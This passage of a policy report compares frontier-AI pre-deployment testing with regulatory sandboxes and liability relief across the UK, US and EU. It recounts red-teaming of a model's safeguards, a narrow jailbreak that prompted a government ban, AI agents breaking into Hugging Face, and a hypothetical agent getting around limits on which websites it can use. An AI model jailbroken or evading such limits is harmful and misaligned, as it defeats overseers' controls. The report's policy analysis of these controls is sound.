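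On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) gives two reasons: a British law would have limited effect because companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, and Britain might lose access to those models if it passed one. Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026) quotes Reynolds calling such a loss "counterproductive".

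The risk is real, but AISI nearly lost access to new models in September, when Britain had no such law, so keeping testing voluntary doesn't secure access either. The EU provides partial evidence of how companies respond when a government takes legal powers. OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the Commission's requests for information since it gained its powers in August. But the EU is a much bigger market than Britain, and companies can accept a request for documents more easily than an order to hold back a release.

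### Voluntary tests in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a new testing process for models with advanced hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, runs the classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* sets out what a developer can do under the order:

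1. It can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability reaches a threshold that officials set with the classified tests.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives the model.
3. It can then work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approvals. It also covers only hacking, so CAISI would have to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons under separate arrangements.

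A developer that volunteers may learn little in return. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government will share its results with developers only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding. The order doesn't define the standard for a covered model, and the evidence is classified, so a developer can hardly challenge a decision that its model is covered.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration finished the detailed framework in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By contrast, anyone can look up the FCA's five criteria before applying to its sandbox.

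On 29 September Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves.

### How Claude Fable 5 passed its tests and was then banned

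Governments tested Claude Fable 5 before its release, and the US government then forced it off the market. In the weeks before the June launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic said the tests showed that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model. It still expected people to find narrower methods and planned to catch these by monitoring use, so it required customer data to be stored for 30 days.

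On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the department used its powers over exports in a way that no earlier US government is known to have done.

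Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the order followed warnings from NSA reviewers and executives at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, about possible jailbreaks. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak method was to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do.

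Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed Amazon's analysis and similarly found no risks beyond those of other available models, including Chinese ones, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

The test results and the ban are consistent. The testers had looked for a universal jailbreak without finding one, and the government acted on what Anthropic believed was a narrow one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a weakness had to be to justify removing a model, and no public rule had set that threshold in advance. A sandbox plan is supposed to include such a rule as a stopping condition. Here, it could have required suspending the model for a universal jailbreak but not for a narrow one that gave attackers nothing new.

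On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic had added a new classifier, which also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

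If CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, the ban is hard to explain on technical grounds. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's conclusion, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in getting its model back. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted or knew something the company didn't.

### A release to customers the government approved

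OpenAI's experience that month was less abrupt. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. About 20 customers had approval when OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, but the company didn't name them. OpenAI expected broader availability within weeks and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

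The limited release resembles a sandbox trial in that a small group used a new product with the government's permission before everyone else could. But there was no public plan with aims, measures of success or an end date, and OpenAI had no published criteria to meet. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access, without a law, a process or oversight. The release may have reduced the risk, but other regulators and developers can learn very little from it.

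### The Commission's power to demand a model

In the EU, the developer does the first round of testing itself, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them by attacking their safeguards. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore know about a model while the developer is still training it.

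Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model under Article 92. It can do so if the provider's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (a connection that lets software send questions to the model) or other technical means, including access to source code. This power is broader than the American order on hacking because it covers any systemic risk.

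The Act sets no standard length for an evaluation and doesn't require the Commission to publish the result. But Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access or breaking the rules on models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

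The main weakness is timing, because a developer may release its model without waiting for the Commission. The Act also exempts research before a model reaches the market, so a developer could dispute a demand for access at that stage. So far the Commission has publicly asked only for information. Its power under Article 92 might work best on a model that is already on sale, where it could lead to a recall, or on the next version of that model.

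### Two different questions

Pre-deployment testing and sandboxes differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Pre-deployment testing | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A model and its safeguards | One product in a chosen use |
| Trigger | The developer's offer in Britain and the US; a demand from the Commission is possible in the EU | A company's application |
| Participant's gain | Expert attacks that reveal weaknesses, and possibly goodwill | Guidance, and often a chance to try the product on real customers |
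| Public exposure | None intended, though an agent may escape | A limited group of users |
| Relief | None | Often a waiver, a restricted licence or protection from fines |
| Power to stop | None at AISI or CAISI; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | The regulator can end the trial |
| Output | Findings about abilities and weaknesses, sometimes classified | An exit report about one use |

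Government testers look for the worst thing a skilled and determined person could get from the model, even if no ordinary customer would try it. In a sandbox, the regulator examines how well a product serves its ordinary users and how the law applies to it. The regulator therefore needs typical users and has to count how often things go wrong.

Suppose the bank builds its mortgage assistant on Fable 5. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, but they did not measure how often the assistant would misstate an interest rate. A six-month trial at the bank could measure that but, like any trial with ordinary customers, would not test the safeguards against hacking.

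The results also lead to different decisions. A regulator who finds that the assistant gives bad advice in 2% of conversations can ask for a warning, a human check or a narrower range of questions. A tester who finds that a model helps beginners make a biological weapon has to tell the developer not to release it in that form. Capping the number of customers wouldn't help much, because one malicious customer could be enough.

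A good test result is also less useful to a developer than a successful sandbox trial. The FCA can lift the restrictions on a firm's licence after a trial succeeds. AISI and CAISI don't grant licences, and Anthropic's participation in testing didn't protect it from the June ban.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

The American and British proposals for compulsory testing would address the same gap, but they give the work to different people.

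Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would rely on private verifiers. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers above certain levels of revenue and spending would have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. They would also have to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they had followed it. For very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether the safeguards were adequate.

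The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, certain acts without human oversight, or a model that evades control. A safeguard is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.

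That standard would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The verifier would have to estimate the benefits of thousands of uses, many of which don't exist yet, and weigh them against a small chance of a disaster. A developer could always argue that its next model might cure diseases. Another problem is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If companies learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law.

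The main objection to the bill is that it depends on an industry that barely exists. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), finds no healthy market for independent verification today. The bill does give verifiers a good reason to be strict. They can lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the threat of losing a licence can't fix a shortage of skilled verifiers.

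ARI would therefore have government examiners test models for five kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. The rules would cover companies that train a model with at least 10^26 calculations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. They would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. A separate team would continuously supervise each developer's safety practices, as the US central bank does with the largest banks.

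Private verifiers could join later, in fields where the government had certified that enough good ones existed. In the last phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of danger, and the government would assign another. Officials would still do some of the examinations themselves to check the verifiers' work, and only they would decide whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

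Staffing is an obvious objection to ARI's plan, which would need examiners and supervisors at several companies at once, because CAISI has far fewer evaluators than AISI. ARI accepts that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every developer and every danger as the number of models grows. It asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, but until Congress provides them, mandatory government tests could delay releases or become superficial.

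ARI also wants the government to be able to stop a model in an emergency, with limits that the June ban didn't have. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the order against Fable 5 would have expired on the evening of 15 June unless officials had defended their evidence in court. This would be an improvement, although a government could still use export controls unless Congress also restricted those.

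In Britain, the Commons committee wants legislation to fill the ten gaps, along with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The main objection is Reynolds's worry about losing access. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters beyond the reach of British law, which is part of the problem. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but Reynolds fears that this kind of rule would lead companies to stay away.

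### Testing first, then a limited trial

A government could use both methods, one after the other. Experts would test the model first, then a small group would use a product built on it under a regulator's supervision. A wider release would follow if both stages went well. The American order already provides for the first stage by giving the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it.

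The test has to come before the sandbox trial because the trial exposes real people to the model. The test needn't add much delay, because 30 days of testing would fit inside the 14 to 19 weeks that the FCA's review and preparation take. But the whole process would still be too slow for most frontier developers. Running a test and then a trial is more practical if the trial is short, or if a bank or hospital plans to use the product for years.

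Fable 5 is some evidence that a limited release can reveal problems an earlier test missed. Amazon was one source of the warnings about the model, and as Anthropic's main cloud backer it would have been a natural trusted partner. If Amazon and a few other companies with strong security teams had received Fable a month before the public, they might have found the same method while very few people had access. Anthropic and the government could then have argued about how important it was without cutting off every customer. Twenty companies that only wanted help with office work would have been much less likely to find the method.

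Joining the two stages also requires the testers to share their results with the sandbox regulator. The regulator needs to know which version the experts tested, which safeguards were on, which dangers they covered and what they left out, but it doesn't need instructions for making a weapon. AISI could put that in a short statement for the MHRA or the FCA. In the United States, where even the developer may not get the full results, a state insurance regulator has little chance of seeing them.

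Changing a model can make both sandbox results and earlier safety tests out of date. Fable's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests, so a company that had tried out a coding assistant before the change would have had to check whether its results still held. If the startup in Lyon trained a licensed model further on job applications, it might weaken the model's refusals, and the original safety test would no longer apply to the version in the trial. The sandbox plan would have to state which changes require the testers to test the model again.

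A British sandbox regulator could refuse to admit a product because AISI had broken the model's safeguards, but the developer could often release the model to the public anyway. A strict entry test would then keep the most worrying models out of the supervised trial without keeping them off the market, and developers that expected to fail would not apply. Testing models before they enter a sandbox would protect people only if passing the test were also a condition of release.

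The EU comes closest to having what this requires. If the AI Office opened its own sandbox, the same body could evaluate a frontier developer's model under Article 92, supervise a limited trial of the chatbot built on it, and restrict the model if either stage revealed a serious risk. The office would still need access to the model before release and many more evaluators. The developer would also have to reveal its model's weaknesses to the authority that can fine it for them.

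## Relief from rules and fines during a trial

Enforcement relief is a regulator's promise to waive a rule, or not to fine a developer for breaking it, during a trial. It could make developers less wary of letting a regulator examine their models. The EU already offers one form of relief, and politicians in the United States and Britain have proposed stronger forms. But most of this relief is from rules on using AI in fields such as medicine and finance, and few of those rules stop a frontier developer from releasing a model.

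### Four kinds of relief

Suppose a rule says that a qualified adviser must approve every mortgage recommendation, and the bank wants its assistant to make some recommendations alone.

With a waiver, the regulator suspends or changes the rule for the trial, so the bank doesn't break it. With a no-action promise, such as the FCA's letters, the rule still applies, but the regulator undertakes not to pursue the bank for breaking it.

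Protection from fines is narrower than a waiver. The regulator gives up the penalty but can still order the bank to change the assistant or end the trial. With binding guidance, the regulator explains how the rule applies and agrees to stand by that explanation. Such guidance would help the bank if it were unclear whether the assistant's answers counted as recommendations. If they clearly did, the bank would need a waiver.

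None of these forms of relief is liability relief, which would directly limit what injured people can recover in court. A waiver can still affect a lawsuit indirectly, because a customer's claim that depends on a company breaking a rule may fail if the rule was waived.

### The EU's protection from fines

The AI Act offers protection from fines. Article 57 does not let authorities waive the Act's requirements, but it directs them to use whatever discretion the law allows to support innovation.

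Under Article 57(12), in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu, the authorities can't fine a participant that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This makes the guidance almost binding in practice. If the French authority approves the Lyon startup's method of checking its ranking tool for bias, it can't later fine the startup for using that method in the trial. It could still order the startup to change the method, because a sandbox leaves the authority's corrective powers intact.

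The protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. If the data protection authority attended meetings but gave no guidance, the developer of the X-ray software could still be fined for the way it used patients' scans.

Participants also remain liable for any damage the trial causes to others. The Regulatory Review reports criticism that this could deter developers from joining. Liability seems unlikely to be a major deterrent, because a company testing the same product outside a sandbox would face the same claims and possibly fines too. A sandbox might add some legal risk by producing records that a claimant could use as evidence, but careful companies keep such records anyway.

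### Whether the protection covers fines for models

The Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under a separate provision, Article 101. At the maximum rate of 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Article 57(12) doesn't mention these fines.

The EU AI Act's protection from fines during a sandbox trial is worded broadly enough to include general-purpose models. It covers "infringements of this Regulation", and the Act sets duties for models as well as systems. But the protection depends on following guidance from a national competent authority, and the Commission, rather than national authorities, enforces the rules on models. If a national authority wrongly told a developer that its safety evaluations were adequate, the Commission would have a good argument that it wasn't bound by the mistake. A developer in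 a national sandbox therefore can't be sure that its model is protected.

The developer would have a much better argument against a fine in a sandbox run by the AI Office. Under Article 57(3a), references to national authorities then mean the AI Office "where relevant", so the developer would be following guidance from the body that enforces the rules on models. If the AI Office had approved the model's evaluations during a trial of the chatbot, the Commission would struggle to justify a fine for those evaluations. The Commission could still reply that the sandbox is for systems and that the protection therefore covers only the rules on systems.

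Even if the developer won that argument, the protection would probably cover only matters within the sandbox plan. For example, a developer with no copyright policy for its model could hardly use a chatbot trial to excuse that gap.

The text also leaves unclear whether a company is protected from fines when it tests an upgrade of a chatbot it already sells. Providers and "prospective providers" both remain liable for damage, but only prospective providers get protection from fines, and such a company is arguably both. The difference in wording may be a drafting error, or the legislators may have wanted to exclude companies whose products are already on the market.

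The article also doesn't cover breaches that began before the trial and came to light during it. This matters a great deal to a frontier developer, which would have done much of its safety testing before applying. A cautious developer would ask the AI Office to state in the sandbox plan which model duties and what period the protection covers. It would also have to accept that the Commission could still restrict or recall the model, which might cost more than a fine.

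### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that would offer waivers. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents it as a way to simplify regulation for American developers while keeping them accountable.

Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), any company subject to federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a US business or planned to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. Large companies could apply on the same terms as small ones, and the product wouldn't have to be new. Unlike EU law, the bill doesn't distinguish models from systems, so a frontier developer would have little trouble qualifying. The bill also covers any business model or production method that uses AI, which might include using a chatbot to plan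 factory shifts.

The waivers would apply to federal agency rules and to related guidance, bulletins and published answers to common questions. They could cover a rule that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not the statute itself.

This distinction could disappoint some sandbox applicants. According to Lawfare, the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. An agency could waive its own regulation, but lenders would still have to give reasons because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statute, also entitles people refused credit to an explanation.

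The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the programme as follows:

1. The company applies to OSTP, lists the rules it wants waived, and explains the benefits and risks.
2. OSTP sends the application within 14 days to each agency responsible for one of those rules.
3. Each agency has 90 days to decide, and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it doesn't object.
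4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide and can overrule the agency.
5. Before the waiver takes effect, the company signs an agreement on how it will reduce the risks.

The agency has to weigh the benefits against three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. The bill defines economic damage as physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. If the bank's assistant persuaded a family to take a mortgage they couldn't afford, their loss wouldn't count as economic damage, though the advice might count as unfair or deceptive.

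A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to agree to each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and couldn't remedy the breach. A developer would replace its model many times in ten years, and the bill doesn't specify whether a new model is a material change.

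In return, the company would have to report any harmful incident within 72 hours, keep records for inspection, and tell consumers on a public website that the product was being tested. It would also send OSTP progress reports 40 days after the start, 30 days after the halfway point, and 30 days before the end. During a two-year waiver, the first two reports would be almost a year apart, which is a long gap for a product whose underlying model may change several times a year.

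Ending a waiver would also be slow. If a company broke its agreement, the director would have to give it at least 30 days to correct the problem before revoking the waiver, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a weekend. An agreement could include a faster way to stop a trial, but the bill doesn't require one.

As long as it kept to the agreement, the company would be safe from government enforcement of the waived rules, including fines and the loss of a licence. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for their actual losses or for a court order. The bill's guarantee doesn't mention punitive damages or claims by people who aren't consumers.

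In June 2026, AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, listed no cosponsors and no action since its introduction. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, Cruz will have to introduce it again.

AI sandbox provisions have also appeared in the proposed CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported in August that civil rights, labour and consumer groups had asked the Senate to remove them.

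### Criticism from the left and the right

Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner argue that Cruz's bill uses innovation as a pretext to create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation (*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, Center for American Progress, September 2026).

Several provisions support this view. OSTP's director could apply for a waiver without waiting for a company to ask, and if the application succeeded, any company could apply to use it. A trial exemption could therefore extend to much of an industry. Every year the director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, which could include any rule the director wanted to repeal "for any reason". Congress would consider the list under a fast procedure that allowed only two hours of debate in the House.

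Cruz's bill can fairly be called "unprecedented" in scale because its programme would cover the whole federal government, but the idea is older. The law firm Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion* compares the programme to AI sandboxes that others had proposed for particular agencies and industries.

The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, points out that the bill doesn't appear to limit how many rules a company can list in an application or how many applications it can submit. James Goodwin objects in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that a White House office could grant nearly unlimited exemptions with little transparency or accountability.

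The complaint about transparency is weaker, because OSTP would have to report every participant and every waived rule to Congress each year. The complaint about accountability is more convincing, because an agency that knew a field well could refuse a waiver as too dangerous, and an office that knew much less about the field could grant it anyway.

The libertarian Cato Institute wants a federal AI sandbox but shares some of these worries. It cites a 2020 World Bank study in which 88% of regulators with sandboxes said they had attracted innovators, and half said they had revised rules because of what they learned. However, these regulators were assessing their own schemes. Cato's example of self-driving cars is better evidence, because California's permits let companies test driverless vehicles that the law otherwise prohibited.

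Cato's main worry about the bill is favouritism. A president could give chosen companies a decade of lighter regulation, and their competitors might then have to join the sandbox to survive. Cato suggests limiting the scope and length of waivers and adding a way to veto both approvals and refusals.

It also notes that the bill provides no money for the extra work. This lack of funding, combined with the rule on missed deadlines, could be the most serious flaw in the design. An agency without enough staff to study an application in time would lose its chance to object, and OSTP could proceed as if the agency had agreed. Complicated applications, including those for frontier models, would be the most likely to get through this way.

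### Britain's AI Growth Lab

Most British sandboxes can only advise companies on existing rules. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), proposes a stronger version. It would let ministers change specific regulations for a supervised trial and make the changes permanent if the trial went well.

The department's most detailed example is radiology. British regulations require identifiable, registered professionals to take legal responsibility for each medical scan and its interpretation. An AI tool can flag a possible tumour or draft a report, but it can't legally report the scan by itself. The Lab could relax that requirement for selected hospitals and measure the results. It might also test AI tools that analyse evidence for planning decisions, or delivery robots, which are subject to road and pavement laws dating as far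 back as 1835.

The government proposes "red lines", meaning rules that no trial could relax. It intends them to include consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Customers would keep their usual ways to seek compensation, and the Lab could end a trial at any time.

The radiology example shows how hard it will be to draw those lines. The regulations protect patients from unnecessary radiation, so they are safety rules in the ordinary sense. The government would have to argue that patients need an accurate report and a good reason for each scan, and that a registered professional is only one way to provide them. That may be true, but it's what the trial would be testing.

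In a House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that could never be changed. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the Lab would have safeguards. The consumer group Which? (2025) wants the rules that cannot be changed to include data protection and protection against discrimination. Both would matter in trials of language models, which often handle personal data and can treat groups of people differently.

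The evidence that such powers would bring benefits is weaker than the department suggests. It says that sandboxes that modify laws produce exceptional economic returns, and cites the FCA's finding that its innovation programme brought products to market 40% faster than standard authorisation. But the FCA relied heavily on restricted licences and advice, so its results provide little evidence about the value of suspending legislation.

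The Lab still has no power to change rules. In May 2026 the government announced that it would include that power in a Regulating for Growth Bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*. The bill was still a proposal in late November, when Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) described the government's plans.

Passing the bill wouldn't immediately open a sandbox either. Under the government's guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), ministers would identify an obstacle and legislate for a sandbox to deal with it. Companies could apply only after that. This is much slower than Cruz's process, but it gives Parliament a say before anyone gets relief.

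Meanwhile, the government has started a version that only gives advice, which it announced in June in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. Four regulators help law firms and technology companies work out how existing rules apply. Legal requirements stay the same, and taking part doesn't amount to approval. In October HM Treasury also promised to look into another scheme defined by a particular use, a sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks.

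### What a frontier developer would gain

The table separates rules that apply to a model or its developer from rules that apply to a particular use. It includes relief that governments have only proposed.

| Rule | What it binds | Possible relief |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties to document and evaluate models | The model | No waiver; protection from fines is uncertain and most plausible in an AI Office sandbox |
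| California's SB 53 on frontier developers | The model's developer | None under the SANDBOX Act, which covers only federal rules |
| US export controls | Foreign access to the model | The SANDBOX Act might cover general regulations |
| Copyright law | Training the model | None under the SANDBOX Act for the statute; a proposed red line in Britain |
| EU requirements for high-risk systems | Uses such as ranking job applicants | Protection from fines |
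| British rules on who reports medical scans | A use in medicine | A Growth Lab waiver |
| US guidance on banks' quantitative models | A use in finance | A SANDBOX Act waiver |
| British regulators' rules for legal services | A use in law | Advice only, so far |

Waivers would mostly affect the second half of the table. The requests Lawfare describes fit this pattern. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wants the US central bank to exclude generative AI from its 2011 guidance on banks' models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points to transport rules that assume a human operator. Relaxing these rules would help banks and makers of driverless vehicles, but developers can already release general-purpose models without complying with them.

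The export controls that the US government used against Fable 5 are an exception, because they kept a model off the market. But Anthropic probably couldn't have used the SANDBOX Act to get a waiver from them. The bill borrows a legal definition of "rule" that excludes measures aimed at particular parties, and the June order applied to one company.

Outside the EU, there is little national law on frontier models to waive. In September, US senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). As of December, Britain's business secretary opposed a dedicated AI law (IBTimes UK, *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law*,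 2026). Even Cato, which favours waivers, accepts that regulation hasn't significantly held back AI for ordinary consumers.

A frontier developer could still gain indirectly. If British hospitals could let AI report some scans without a radiologist, they would probably buy more AI, and some of the money would go to the companies whose models that AI used. A developer that sold its own product in a regulated field, such as a chatbot that gives personal investment advice, would gain directly, just as a startup would. The British government says it would welcome applications from global AI developers as well as startups.

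In the EU, a frontier developer could at best hope to get a clear answer about its model from the AI Office and protection from a fine for acting on that answer. This could be valuable when the possible fine is hundreds of millions of euros. But written guidance could provide much of the same benefit without a trial, if the Commission were willing to stand by it.

Waivers would become much more important to frontier developers if Congress passed a law on models and left the details to an agency. Under the SANDBOX Act, for instance, OSTP couldn't waive the duty in Obernolte's FRONTIER Act to use licensed verifiers, but it could exempt a developer from the Commerce Department's regulations on how the verifiers do their work. The exemption could last up to ten years, and OSTP could grant it even if the Commerce Department objected.

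## Whether relief should cover catastrophic harm

Neither the EU's protection from fines nor the SANDBOX Act would stop injured consumers from suing for their actual losses. Some US states have considered liability relief that could stop such suits. A 2026 Illinois bill would have protected developers specifically from claims over the largest disasters, where relief is hardest to justify. Such immunity would weaken a developer's incentive to be careful less than critics usually assume, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company little reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for.

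### The case for relief

Suppose a developer finds during a sandbox trial that its shopping agent sometimes gets around a limit on which websites it can use. If the developer reports this, the regulator can warn other companies. But the report is also dated proof that the developer knew about the problem, and a lawyer could use it against the developer after a later accident. A company that fears this may investigate less or write less down. Relief would reduce the legal risk of reporting problems honestly.

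Relief would also make the regulator's guidance more valuable. Without relief, a developer that uses a safeguard the regulator approved would have to pay damages if a court later found that safeguard careless. A developer that expects this might ignore the guidance or stay out of the sandbox.

Following good guidance already helps in court, which weakens the argument about guidance. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that voluntary standards can influence what US courts consider reasonable care. But meeting those standards doesn't guarantee that a court will find the care reasonable. In a 1932 case, a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although it was common practice. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

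It is harder to tell how much the fear of lawsuits keeps frontier developers away from regulators. Miller (2026) reported in *It's just a bill* that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill but told the state senate in May that it did not support the bill's liability protection. Anthropic had opposed the bill in April. Both companies may have wanted to avoid an unpopular position. But they also endorsed a stricter bill with compulsory outside audits, so they were evidently willing to accept outside scrutiny without immunity.

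### People who never agreed to the trial

The bank's customers can read a warning and decide whether to try its mortgage assistant, but people who live near a power station can't opt out of a trial of an agent that might attack it. If the law then stops them from suing, they bear the losses from an experiment that benefits someone else.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill that originally offered broad immunity, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the pedestrian's family couldn't have recovered damages from either the car company or the software developer unless the misconduct was intentional.

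The same example undermines the argument that relief encourages openness. The committee pointed out that a company protected from everything except intentional harm has a reason not to look for problems, because knowing about them could make the harm look intentional. Relief encourages disclosure only if companies lose that relief when they fail to investigate or report problems.

A catastrophe adds another difficulty, because the company's money would run out long before it had compensated everyone, whatever the law said about liability.

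### How little liability a disaster creates

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty, which he called the judgment-proof problem, in a 1986 article. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has too little financial reason to prevent harms larger than its assets.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm, the probability multiplied by the loss, is $100 million a year. If the developer has only $50 billion to lose, its expected liability is $50 billion divided by 10,000, or $5 million a year. The other $95 million of expected harm falls on victims and taxpayers.

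Now suppose that better security would halve the risk for $20 million a year. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $2.5 million, so a developer that considered liability alone wouldn't buy it.

Full immunity would reduce the developer's expected liability from $5 million to nothing. That is a small change compared with the $95 million that the developer would never have paid anyway. For a smaller disaster, immunity makes much more difference:

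| Yearly risk | Expected harm | Expected liability of a firm with $50 billion | Expected liability with full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion | $100 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |

In the last two rows, the firm can pay for all the harm, so liability gives it the right incentive and immunity removes that incentive entirely. Immunity therefore weakens incentives most for disasters that are very large but that the firm could still pay for. The Illinois bill's protection would have started at $1 billion of property damage, well inside that range.

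The calculation leaves out some reasons to be careful. A developer would lose customers after a disaster even if nobody could sue it, and its staff presumably don't want to cause deaths. It might also fear bankruptcy much more than its expected liability suggests. But if it does, the threat of lawsuits gives it a stronger reason to be careful than the table shows, and immunity would remove that extra incentive too.

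### Trading verification for protection

California's SB 813 was originally the boldest attempt to offer liability relief in return for outside checks. Under the version Senator Jerry McNerney presented in spring 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models and products. Certification would be an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, so a defendant who proved it would defeat the claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

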